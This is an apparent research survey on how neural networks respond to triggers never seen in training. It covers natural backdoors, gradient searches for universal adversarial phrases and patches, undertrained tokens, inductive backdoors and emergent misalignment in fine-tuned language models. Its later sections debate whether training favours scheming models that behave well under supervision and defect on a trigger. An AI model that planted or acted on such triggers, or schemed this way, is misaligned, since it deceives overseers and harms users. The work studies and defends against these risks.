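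The number of input dimensions probably matters more. An input with one coordinate can change only in size or sign, so it cannot move in a new direction that the weights are insensitive to. The networks in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* had only one input dimension, and between their two training points their predictions differed from one another instead of reverting to a constant.

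Realistic shifts may also be too mild for proofs about distant inputs to apply. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studied pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. It proved that its method of detecting harmful shifts works if the shifted inputs' features are nearly perpendicular to those of familiar inputs. None of the ten benchmarks checked met the theorem's condition, although the condition uses worst-case constants and may be stricter than necessary. The effect the method relies on still appeared on nine of the ten.

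### Defaults in language models

For a language model trained to predict the next token, the optimal constant solution is the frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that models move toward these frequencies when they are uncertain, and that some neurons push the output toward or away from them. Other neurons lower the model's confidence by enlarging its final internal state in directions that barely affect the token scores. Layer normalization then divides the whole state by a larger number, which shrinks the scores. These measurements used ordinary text, so they cover difficult inputs but not off-support ones.

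Fine-tuning can replace this default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model did poorly on it. In one version of the data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached half B and half C rather than the overall answer frequencies in the fine-tuning data.

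On short-answer questions, labeling unfamiliar training examples "I don't know" taught the model to give that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. The model did not learn this pattern when the same number of "I don't know" labels were unrelated to familiarity.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, a correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since guessing among four options scores −1.75 on average. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. In all these tests, the new questions came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning questions, which included unfamiliar ones, so the model could learn what to do when it lacked knowledge. A model cannot learn in this way how to respond to a trigger that never occurs in training.

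Longer responses from language models take several forms under uncertainty, rather than reverting to one constant text. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) describes repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as fallback behaviors, and finds that larger models produce fewer repeated facts and more hallucinations.

### Small triggers in familiar inputs

A trigger usually changes only a small part of an input. Suppose the classifier's signal of +4 for a typical A comes equally from 20 regions of an image, and a patch covers one of them. If the network doesn't respond to the patch, the signal falls to 3.8 and the probability of A stays at 99%. If the patch contributes −6, the probability falls to 21% and the answer changes to B. The output doesn't revert to 70/30 in either case.

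*Adversarial Patch* (2017) presents small printed patches that make image classifiers ignore the rest of the scene and report a class the attacker chose. *PatchGuard* (2020) explains that if a patch can alter only a few local features, it must produce abnormally high values in them to cause an error. These patches come from a deliberate search, so they show that such inputs exist but not how often an arbitrary new pattern would have the same effect.

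Kang and colleagues found a similar exception in 2023 when they altered handwritten digits with a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. The altered digits were easy to distinguish from the training data, yet the network's outputs were farther from the optimal constant solution than on ordinary digits, and its features were larger throughout.

Reversion can also fail without an attacker. A network trained to estimate age from faces reverted when the images were blurred but not when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. More noise led to larger feature values and higher predicted ages. The researchers suggest that the network may have treated uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar pattern can increase feature values if it resembles something the network learned to use.

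For the same reason, their measure of distance cannot show whether a trigger will cause reversion. A set of ordinary photographs that all carry the same unfamiliar patch could score close to 1 because the patch makes them easy to pick out, even though most of each photograph is familiar.

### Whether a constant default is simple

A constant function has degree 0 and zero sensitivity, and networks tend to learn it first. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that deep linear networks with constant terms pass through the optimal constant solution early in training, and they observed the same phase in convolutional networks. This could explain why a trained network's constant terms still encode that solution.

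But a network that gives useful answers on familiar inputs and a constant elsewhere doesn't compute a constant function. In the three-voter example, if voter 1 always votes +1 in training, the result there is −1 only when voters 2 and 3 both vote −1. One continuation ignores voter 1 and has degree 2 and an average sensitivity of 1 over all eight inputs. Another reverts to the more common result, +1, whenever voter 1 votes −1, and has degree 3 but an average sensitivity of only 0.75. A preference for low degree therefore favors ignoring voter 1, while a preference for low sensitivity favors reverting to +1.

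### When the default is safe

Reversion can make a system more cautious if its designer chooses a suitable loss. In one task, Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that predicts rewards should abstain when it reverts. On four image datasets, such networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar and received higher rewards than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained.

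The same rewards don't guarantee caution when one class is much more common. With the 70/30 data, always choosing A earns −0.5, so abstaining is better. If 90% of the examples are A, always choosing A earns +0.5, so the default is to choose A. A system trained mostly on requests that deserved approval could likewise default to approving unfamiliar ones. Rocha and colleagues consider a constant default more dangerous in some respects than growing outputs, because a plausible value attracts less suspicion.

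## Triggers that were never trained, in ordinary and fine-tuned models

A model can have triggers that nobody put there. In classifiers trained normally on clean data, researchers have found patterns that change the answer on almost any input. Fine-tuned language models can also respond to triggers absent from their fine-tuning data. A new trigger often relies on familiar features, so we need to ask how unfamiliar each trigger was.

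### Patches that switch ordinary image classifiers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call such a trigger a natural backdoor. They define it as a fixed transformation, such as pasting on a patch, that makes a model misclassify most inputs although people would still label them correctly. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 language models, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built to find planted triggers, found at most 65.

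To find a patch, they kept the network's weights fixed and optimized the input instead. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mδ,

where the mask m determines which pixels to replace and δ is the pattern that replaces them. The search adjusts m and δ until the network gives a chosen label to as many clean images as possible. A penalty rises steeply once the patch exceeds a size limit.

One patch covering about 1% of the image made a standard classifier give the chosen label to 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. Another kind of trigger spread a faint, rippled pattern, mainly of fine detail, over the whole image. It succeeded on 89.4% of inputs on average across 20 models.

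Spectral bias does not rule out a trigger made of fine detail, because the two involve different kinds of frequency. Spectral bias concerns how rapidly the output varies as the input changes, whereas the ripples in such a trigger are rapid changes from one pixel to the next within a single image. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 50,176 pixels, with weights of +0.01 and −0.01 in a checkerboard pattern. This function is linear, so it is as simple as possible by the spectral measure. Yet adding a matching checkerboard that changes each pixel by only 0.02 raises the score by about 10.

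Any particular patch was almost certainly absent from training, so an image containing it is strictly off-support. However, the patch's pixel values are ordinary, and the network may respond to it through features learned from real photographs. Tao and colleagues name dataset composition as the main cause of natural backdoors, with architecture and training procedure also contributing.

They could also remove the natural backdoors they studied by retraining on the triggers, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same networks could therefore represent functions that lacked those triggers and fitted the task almost as well, but ordinary training did not select them.

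### Ordinary words that act as triggers

Tao and colleagues found similar triggers in text. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a sentiment classifier's answer on 90% of the reviews in two film datasets. The word is neither new nor rare, and it may have had negative associations because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had already developed a way to search for short phrases that push a model toward a chosen wrong answer on any input. The search starts by placing a filler phrase, such as "the the the", in front of many examples. It uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible replacement word would push the model toward that answer, keeps the most promising candidates, and repeats. The researchers then tested the resulting phrase on new examples.

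For a sentiment classifier, the search excluded openly emotional words and produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy fell to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

A single word can act as a trigger in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, putting "nobody" in front of the second lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. The same word lowered another model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%, although that model had not been used to find the trigger. On pairs that already contradicted each other, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

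Wallace and colleagues found that these triggers matched known biases in the training data. Treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction is a very simple rule, and it helps on ordinary examples if the word occurs mostly in contradictions. Here a preference for simple features can create a trigger. The triggers' success on a second model also suggests that the response comes from the shared training data. If it came from weights still at their random initial values, as with features that never varied in training, we would expect each network to have a different trigger.

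To build a trigger for a reading-comprehension model, researchers chose a violent phrase that never occurs in the dataset and surrounded it with words such as "why" and "because". The model they attacked gave the phrase as its answer to 31.6% of "why" questions, and a more advanced model did so for 49.7%. Adding the phrase alone was much less effective. The models had learned to select answers near certain words, and the trigger placed those words around an unfamiliar phrase.

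As with the printed patches described earlier, a search selected all of these triggers, so their success rates don't show how often an arbitrary pattern would work. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^12 three-word phrases. If one phrase in a billion were an effective trigger, a thousand would exist, but someone who tried a million phrases at random would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who can search needs only one trigger to exist, but the chance of hitting one by accident depends on how common they are.

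### Tokens that training barely touched

Some inputs to language models come closer to being truly new. Engineers build a model's vocabulary with a separate program, the tokenizer, often from different text than the model is trained on, so some tokens enter the vocabulary although the training text hardly ever contains them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for such tokens in a wide range of open models.

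Training leaves the input vector of an unseen token short, so they treated an unusually short vector as a sign that a token might be unseen. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, they instead compared each token's vector with those of tokens known to be unused, because training pushes the vectors of tokens that are never the right answer in a common direction.

They took the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary and gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it very likely to produce a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%.

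| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The confirmed tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX has few because its developers built the tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has many more.

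Land and Bartolo distinguish untrained tokens, which never occurred in training, from undertrained ones, which occurred very rarely. Only untrained tokens are off-support. For one model whose training text is public, their indicators of undertraining correlated closely with how often each token had appeared.

Weight decay shrinks an untrained token's vector, but the vector's random direction may keep much of its influence. Many models normalize each token's vector, dividing it by its own size, before the first layer uses it. Halving the vector then makes no difference to that layer, unless the vector is so small that the constant added to avoid division by zero becomes important.

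These tokens can lead to invented or garbled output, and Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use them to bypass a model's safeguards. But their test measures only whether the model fails to produce a token, not whether the token switches the model to some other coherent behavior. An essentially random vector seems more likely to disrupt an answer than to produce a coherent alternative, although it could resemble a useful vector by chance.

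### Triggers withheld from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments can test more organized responses. Researchers train a model to behave differently when certain triggers are present, then test it on related triggers that they left out of training.

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to show a behavior when given news headlines from after their pretraining cutoff, and to behave normally when given older ones. The behavior also appeared with other post-cutoff headlines that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The models already represented the difference between past and future events, since simple classifiers could tell them apart with about 90% accuracy from the models' internal activity. The test headlines were new, but fine-tuning had included both past and future headlines, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model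 sees only past events in every stage of training.

How far a behavior spreads to unseen triggers can depend on the set of triggers used in training. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), researchers trained coding models to insert security flaws when clues in the context suggested that other AI agents were involved. They withheld five kinds of clue from training. A model trained on a broad set of other clues inserted flaws in response to the withheld ones 97.6% of the time by one measure and 66% by another. After training on a narrow set, the rate was 18.5%. The broad dataset was also larger, so either its variety or its size could explain the difference.

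Models do not always learn the rule that seems more compact. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers planted an exact phrase as a trigger using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They expected the model to respond to any phrase of the same general form, since that rule should take less room to store than the exact wording. Tests with 42 phrases contradicted this prediction and supported a narrower rule. The general rule may not be more compact for a pretrained model, even if it seems so to a researcher.

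In these experiments, the fine-tuning data contained examples of the triggered behavior. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) withheld both the behavior and the trigger. An inductive backdoor is a conditional behavior that a model acquires by generalizing, without having seen its trigger in fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator, the opposite of what it had learned in fine-tuning.

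Another experiment trained a model to answer in the manner of a US president when a prompt contained that president's code, then tested it on codes the researchers had withheld from training. Some runs generalized to the withheld codes and others did not, although the runs differed only in their random seed. As with the grammar rules that small transformers learned, good performance on the training data did not determine how a run generalized.

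Betley and colleagues attribute these results to generalization rather than memorization. The model infers part of a pattern from the fine-tuning data and fills in the rest from its existing knowledge. The Terminator data fit the rule "pursue benevolent goals whatever the year", which a preference for low degree would favor because the rule ignores the year. The data also fit the rule "act as this character would", which would need a long description from scratch but only a short one for a model that has read about the films. A description-length account can therefore explain the result if it measures length relative to what the model already knows, but using it to make predictions would require measuring that knowledge first.

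A replication on a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, gives some support to this explanation. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. A set of features that controlled several kinds of planted backdoor did not reliably control an inductive one. Only two features did so consistently, and both were specific to that backdoor's subject matter, Hebrew text and content about Israel. The inductive backdoor seems to have depended on knowledge about the topic rather than a general mechanism for responding to triggers.

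Attempts to make fine-tuning safer can also create unplanned triggers. In inoculation prompting, engineers whose data contain an unwanted trait add an instruction that asks for the trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards to keep the trait out of the model's usual behavior. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that prompts never used in training could bring the trait back. These prompts might share keywords with the original instruction, copy its structure or even negate it. The training seems to make the trait conditional on something broader than the exact instruction. Supplying the trait through a temporary set of extra weights, instead of a prompt, produced fewer and weaker triggers.

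### Narrow and general solutions

Behaviors that spread without any special trigger raise the same question. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the finding was published had not expected it, and develops simpler examples for study.

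The effect has since appeared in many models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports were tested on 168 prompts from other areas. They gave misaligned answers in a minority of tests (26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%).

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a narrow solution, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, or a general one. Both fit the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training usually leads to the general solution. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. For weight changes of the same norm, the general solution had lower loss on the fine-tuning data, and disturbing the weight changes damaged its performance less.

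This is among the most direct tests of whether a simplicity measure can explain behavior outside the fine-tuning data. Training finds the general solution, which is simpler as measured by parameter norm. But the researchers made the comparison after they knew which solution training finds, so it supports simplicity as an explanation without showing that the measure could have predicted the result.

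A small calculation shows that a preference for small norm does not always favor the general solution. Let m be +1 for medical questions and −1 for all others, so m is frozen at +1 during fine-tuning. Suppose the model's tendency to give a harmful answer is

h = au + bvm.

Fine-tuning changes u and v, which start at zero. The fixed numbers a and b describe the pretrained model. The larger a is, the more easily a small change in the weights makes all answers harmful, and the larger b is, the more easily such a change separates medical answers from others.

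To reach h = 4 on medical questions, the general solution uses au = 4 and v = 0. The narrow solution uses au = 2 and bv = 2, which gives h = 0 on other questions. If a = 3 and b = 1, u² + v² is about 1.8 for the general solution and 4.4 for the narrow one. If a = b = 1, u² + v² is 16 for the general solution and 8 for the narrow one. The preference for a small norm is the same in both cases, but what the model learned in pretraining determines which solution has the smaller norm.

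### Whether changing the norm penalty changes the spread

The calculation suggests that stronger weight decay would not make harmful behavior spread further, even if small norm favors general solutions. With a = 3 and b = 1, plain gradient descent changes u three times as fast as v, so the effect on other questions is always 80% of the effect on medical ones. Weight decay shrinks u and v in proportion, so the ratio stays at 80%. The optimizer Adam would change u and v equally and give a ratio of 50%, which would also stay constant during training.

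Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a similar pattern in five language models. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe or excessively flattering answers on one topic and measured how often such answers appeared on other topics. They then converted each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, and on this scale the results for each pair of topics fell close to a straight line across models and training settings. With a slope of 0.5, for example, raising the rate on the trained topic from 50% to 84% might raise it on another topic from 16% to 31%.

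Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line. For one 14-billion-parameter model, changing the weight decay or using LoRA instead of training all the weights altered the slope for unsafe answers by at most 0.13. These settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned on the trained topic.

This counts against weight decay for controlling the spread, but it doesn't refute the norm-based explanation, because a simple model with a norm preference has the same property. The choice of layers to train mattered more. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers by a median of 0.28 in the same 14-billion-parameter model. In the calculation, these layers may have a different ratio of a to b. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behavior appeared about as often on other topics as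 on the trained one.

### Challenges to a single general solution

Explanations based on a general solution are less clear if different datasets produce different solutions. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) argued that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop much the same "misalignment direction" in their internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found this only for some datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical directions. For medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, which means the two directions were essentially unrelated.

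Removing the direction from insecure code made a model trained on medical advice more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

The format of the data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while preserving the content. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If "general" misalignment were one low-norm solution that any harmful dataset leads to, the format should matter less.

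In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect but questioned how easily training can reverse it. They alternated between training on harmful and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and later harmful training no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful training worked again. Their experiments used a single base model, and they cast more doubt on claims about recovery than on the initial spread.

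### How pretraining can decide the response

A fine-tuning set of insecure code may contain no questions about marriage and no mention of the year 1984, but the pretraining data covers both. A model's response to these inputs may therefore reflect associations from pretraining and provide little evidence about the architecture's bias.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, provide evidence that pretraining affects how a model responds to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in a model's pretraining on insecure code, using the same procedure each time. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining continued. The architecture and fine-tuning data were the same for every checkpoint, so neither can explain the difference.

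Similar instability appeared without fine-tuning. In one experiment, the prompt contained about 100 harmless biographical facts about a historical figure, and the model was asked further questions about that person. After two trillion tokens of pretraining, a 32-billion-parameter model consistently named the figure about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required connecting several facts still varied between 20% and 95% across neighboring checkpoints. Performance on ordinary tests remained stable, so one could not use those tests to tell which checkpoints make the connection.

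The context of fine-tuning can also interact with pretrained behavior. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models to each show one of four behaviors, such as flattery or cheating on coding tests. Each model always received the same opening instruction during training. They then measured how much more often the behavior appeared under that instruction than under others.

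Behaviors stayed more closely tied to an instruction when the instruction put the model in a state further from its default. This distance, measured before fine-tuning from the model's internal activity on ordinary web text, correlated with how narrowly the behavior generalized (on average, 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other).

To test whether the distance matters causally, they first trained a model to respond under a playful instruction the way it does by default. When they later trained the model to flatter under that instruction, the gap between the trained context and the others fell from 26 points to 5.6. For cheating on coding tests, the gap fell from 18.5 points to about zero. A rare instruction used throughout fine-tuning can thus become a trigger or make no difference, depending partly on the model's earlier training.

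### Attempts to predict the response

If pretraining influences the response, measurements of a pretrained model might help forecast it. Li and colleagues used the base model's internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning prompts. More distant prompts generally produced less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets. This figure overstates how well the method would work for a single prompt, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result.

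Mukherjee and colleagues predicted how often a behavior would appear on a new topic from its rate on the trained topic. They fitted a line relating the two rates to four models and applied it to the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. The method still requires fine-tuning the new model, so it can replace only some of the testing.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured 24 traits, such as cooperation and power-seeking, and tested how training a model toward one trait changed the others. They asked a leading language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to predict these side effects without seeing any results. Its best predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes. Results from the same training on other models predicted the changes much better, with a correlation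 of 0.71.

Some side effects would have been hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they could not tell how much of the remaining error came from chance differences between runs.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a method that examines the training data together with the model before fine-tuning, using a fraction of the compute that fine-tuning requires. In one test, it correctly predicted that training would produce an unintended preference for pandas, but it greatly underestimated how often, predicting 23.2% of answers when the actual rate was 63.4%. Methods that looked only for keywords or related meanings in the data predicted no change.

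None of these forecasts concerns an arbitrary unseen trigger. Li and colleagues ran the closest test. They appended random tokens to prompts and measured how misalignment changed. Simple distance from the fine-tuning data did not predict the changes. A more detailed measure predicted them reasonably well across models, but the researchers had fitted it to the answers of already fine-tuned models.

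## Arguments from simplicity to behavior on triggers

A scheming model would behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. It would need some sign that training is over, which would act as a trigger. If that sign never occurred in training, a schemer and a well-behaved model can have the same training loss and pass the same tests. Researchers have therefore used simplicity arguments to predict which of the two models training is likely to produce, and they disagree widely.

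### Whether schemers are simpler

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examines the argument that simplicity favors schemers in his report *Scheming AIs*. Almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to behave well in training, so training could settle on a very simple one. A model that shares its designers' goal must have that specific goal, which may be complicated.

"Simple" can mean that an algorithm is short when rewritten as code. Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters a network uses for the algorithm, because the network has only a limited number of them. He warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable in advance", since that would make simpler models more likely by definition.

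Carlsmith also estimates how much a simpler goal could reduce the number of parameters a schemer needs. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to behave well in training, so a simpler goal only reduces the parameters needed to select a concept as the goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, the reduction is at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small. Reasoning about when to misbehave might also take extra parameters.

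Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training selects models. Fifty bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way.

### A parody and its weakness

In an essay for the blog AI Optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized arguments for expecting AI systems to scheme. They parodied the simplicity argument by reasoning that a network that memorizes its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same output. A network that generalizes has to behave in complex ways on those inputs. By this reasoning, memorizing is simpler, and training should prefer it. Since networks do generalize, Belrose and Pope reject this form of argument.

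However, the parody considers only what the network does outside the training set. In one of their own examples, a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits generalized to new problems. Each sum carries about 14 bits of information, so a program that memorizes the answers must store about 14,000 bits, plus the problems they belong to. A program that adds is far shorter. The argument about schemers compares the lengths of whole programs, so the parody doesn't refute it.

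This reply is less reassuring about triggers. A program needs a long list to separate 992 addition problems from all the others, but only one comparison to check whether a status flag is set to "test" or "live". The rule "if the flag is set to live, always give the same output" therefore adds very little to a program's length. That networks fail to memorize doesn't show that they will lack short exceptions of this kind.

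Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer, they argue, must instead change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle cues. But a long trigger hardly raises a function's average sensitivity, as shown earlier, and a cue that seems subtle to a person may cause a large change in a model's internal activity. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, while one commenter put it at about 25%.

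### The cost of an added clause

Evan Hubinger, whose simplicity arguments Carlsmith discusses, objected in the comments on the AI Optimists essay that one should count programs rather than functions. Many programs compute the same function, because adding unused code to a program doesn't change what it does. Of all strings of N bits, 2^(N − L) begin with a given program of L bits. If a computer runs that program and ignores the rest of the string, a random string will produce the program's behavior with probability 2^(−L), so shorter programs are more probable.

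This prior gives the best argument that simplicity protects against triggers. Let program A have L bits and fit the training data. Program B is the same, but with an added clause, "if the trigger appears, do otherwise", that takes m more bits. The trigger never occurs in training, so the data fit both programs equally well and Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged:

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = 2^(−(L + m)) / 2^(−L) = 2^(−m).

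If m is 40, program A is about a trillion times as probable as program B. More training data will not change these odds unless some of it contains the trigger.

The argument assumes that training roughly follows such a prior. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo brought up Hubinger's example in another comment, Belrose replied that infinite bit strings are irrelevant to deep learning, and that the relevant probabilities come from the distribution of a network's initial parameters. For networks with seven input bits, Mingard and colleagues found that those probabilities do roughly halve with each extra bit of description. Nobody has shown that the same rate holds for a large language model.

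Carlsmith doubts that the general theorem behind this relationship adds much. Any probability distribution over functions defines a code in which the probable functions have short descriptions, so the theorem may amount only to the claim that probable functions are probable. He finds the measurements with ordinary compression schemes more informative.

He finds another reason for training to favor simplicity more convincing: a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other useful work. This pressure would protect only weakly against a trigger, because a 40-parameter clause uses only one part in 25 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

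The argument also assumes that responding to the trigger requires adding something to a program that would otherwise ignore it. But a general rule may already include the response. For example, a transformer that learned the AND of 20 bits responded to five of them that had never changed in training. Inductive backdoors in language models also seem to come from broader patterns.

Scheming could work the same way. A program that pursues some long-term goal by whatever means work might behave well under supervision and badly without it, with no separate clause for either case. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises the concern that many forms of regularization may favor such models, because planning toward goals is a more general strategy than the alternatives. The comparison is then between two different programs, with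 lengths L1 and L2. The odds of the first against the second are 2^(L2 − L1), and we don't know which one is shorter.

Finally, the number of bits depends on the programming language. Suppose a translator between two languages takes 50 bits in each direction. The length of any program differs by at most 50 bits between the languages, so the difference in length between two programs can change by up to 100. A clause that adds 40 bits to a program in one language could make it 60 bits shorter in the other. Theorists often ignore such constants because they don't grow with the length of the program, but here they can reverse the conclusion.

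Simplicity should be measured in a description language that matches the architecture and, for a fine-tuned model, what the model already represents. A language model that has read about software releases may already represent the difference between testing and use. If it has a million concepts, picking one as the trigger takes about 20 bits, while specifying a string of 20 random characters from an alphabet of 64 takes 120. The simplicity argument is therefore stronger against meaningless triggers than against the meaningful ones that a schemer would use.

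### The absence of training pressure

The opposite argument is that training puts no pressure on how a model responds to an unseen trigger, so we have no reason to expect one response over another. Belrose and Pope discuss a similar argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made about evolution. If the black dots around a frog are usually flies, a frog that snaps at black dots catches as many flies as one that snaps at flies. Natural selection therefore can't favor one frog over the other, although they would behave differently in a world with other black dots.

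The premise is correct in that an unseen trigger contributes nothing to the loss. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because leaving an input out of training doesn't make all responses to it equally likely. Training on some inputs changes the parameters that determine the output on others. In the addition example, the network trained on 992 of 100 million possible problems, yet it learned to solve new ones, which had contributed nothing to the loss either.

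Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a loss term that rewarded networks for errors on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had almost perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on new data. They were usually close in parameter space to the networks that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training avoids these functions even though the network can represent them.

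Assigning equal probabilities also gives contradictory answers. Suppose a system's input has 39 ordinary bits and a flag that was always set to "test" in training. The probability that the system ignores the flag is 1/2 if we treat "responds to the flag" and "ignores the flag" as equally likely, but 1 in 2^(2^39) if we treat every way of labeling the 2^39 inputs with the flag set to "live" as equally likely. The training data give no reason to prefer either way of counting.

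Addition is limited evidence about triggers because the new problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. Developers have also had years of feedback on that kind of generalization. Belrose and Pope claimed that deep learning is biased toward generalizing the way people want. In the comments, Kokotajlo compared this to claiming that the laws of ballistics bias projectiles toward their targets. Gunners hit targets because they have learned how to aim. Developers who discard models that fail their tests get no similar feedback about a trigger that the tests don't contain.

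Belrose also argued that the difference between training and deployment is usually mild, that developers often retrain models on data from deployment, and that the difference matters much only if one already believes that a model is scheming. Kokotajlo replied with the example of a classifier whose training photographs showed tanks only by day and scenes without tanks only at night. The classifier might learn to detect daylight, and one can worry about this without assuming that it has a hidden purpose. Retraining would add a trigger to the training data only after the trigger had appeared at least once. That delay may be acceptable if the result is a mislabeled photograph, but not if the model's first response to the trigger does serious harm.

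### Detecting a function altered at a random trigger

Even if training can produce a function with a trigger, we may be able to detect the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class, and receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f at the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. A defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which pair it received.

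The answer depends on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the lowest achievable probability of error is within a constant factor of dε, up to a maximum of 1/2. Detection is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

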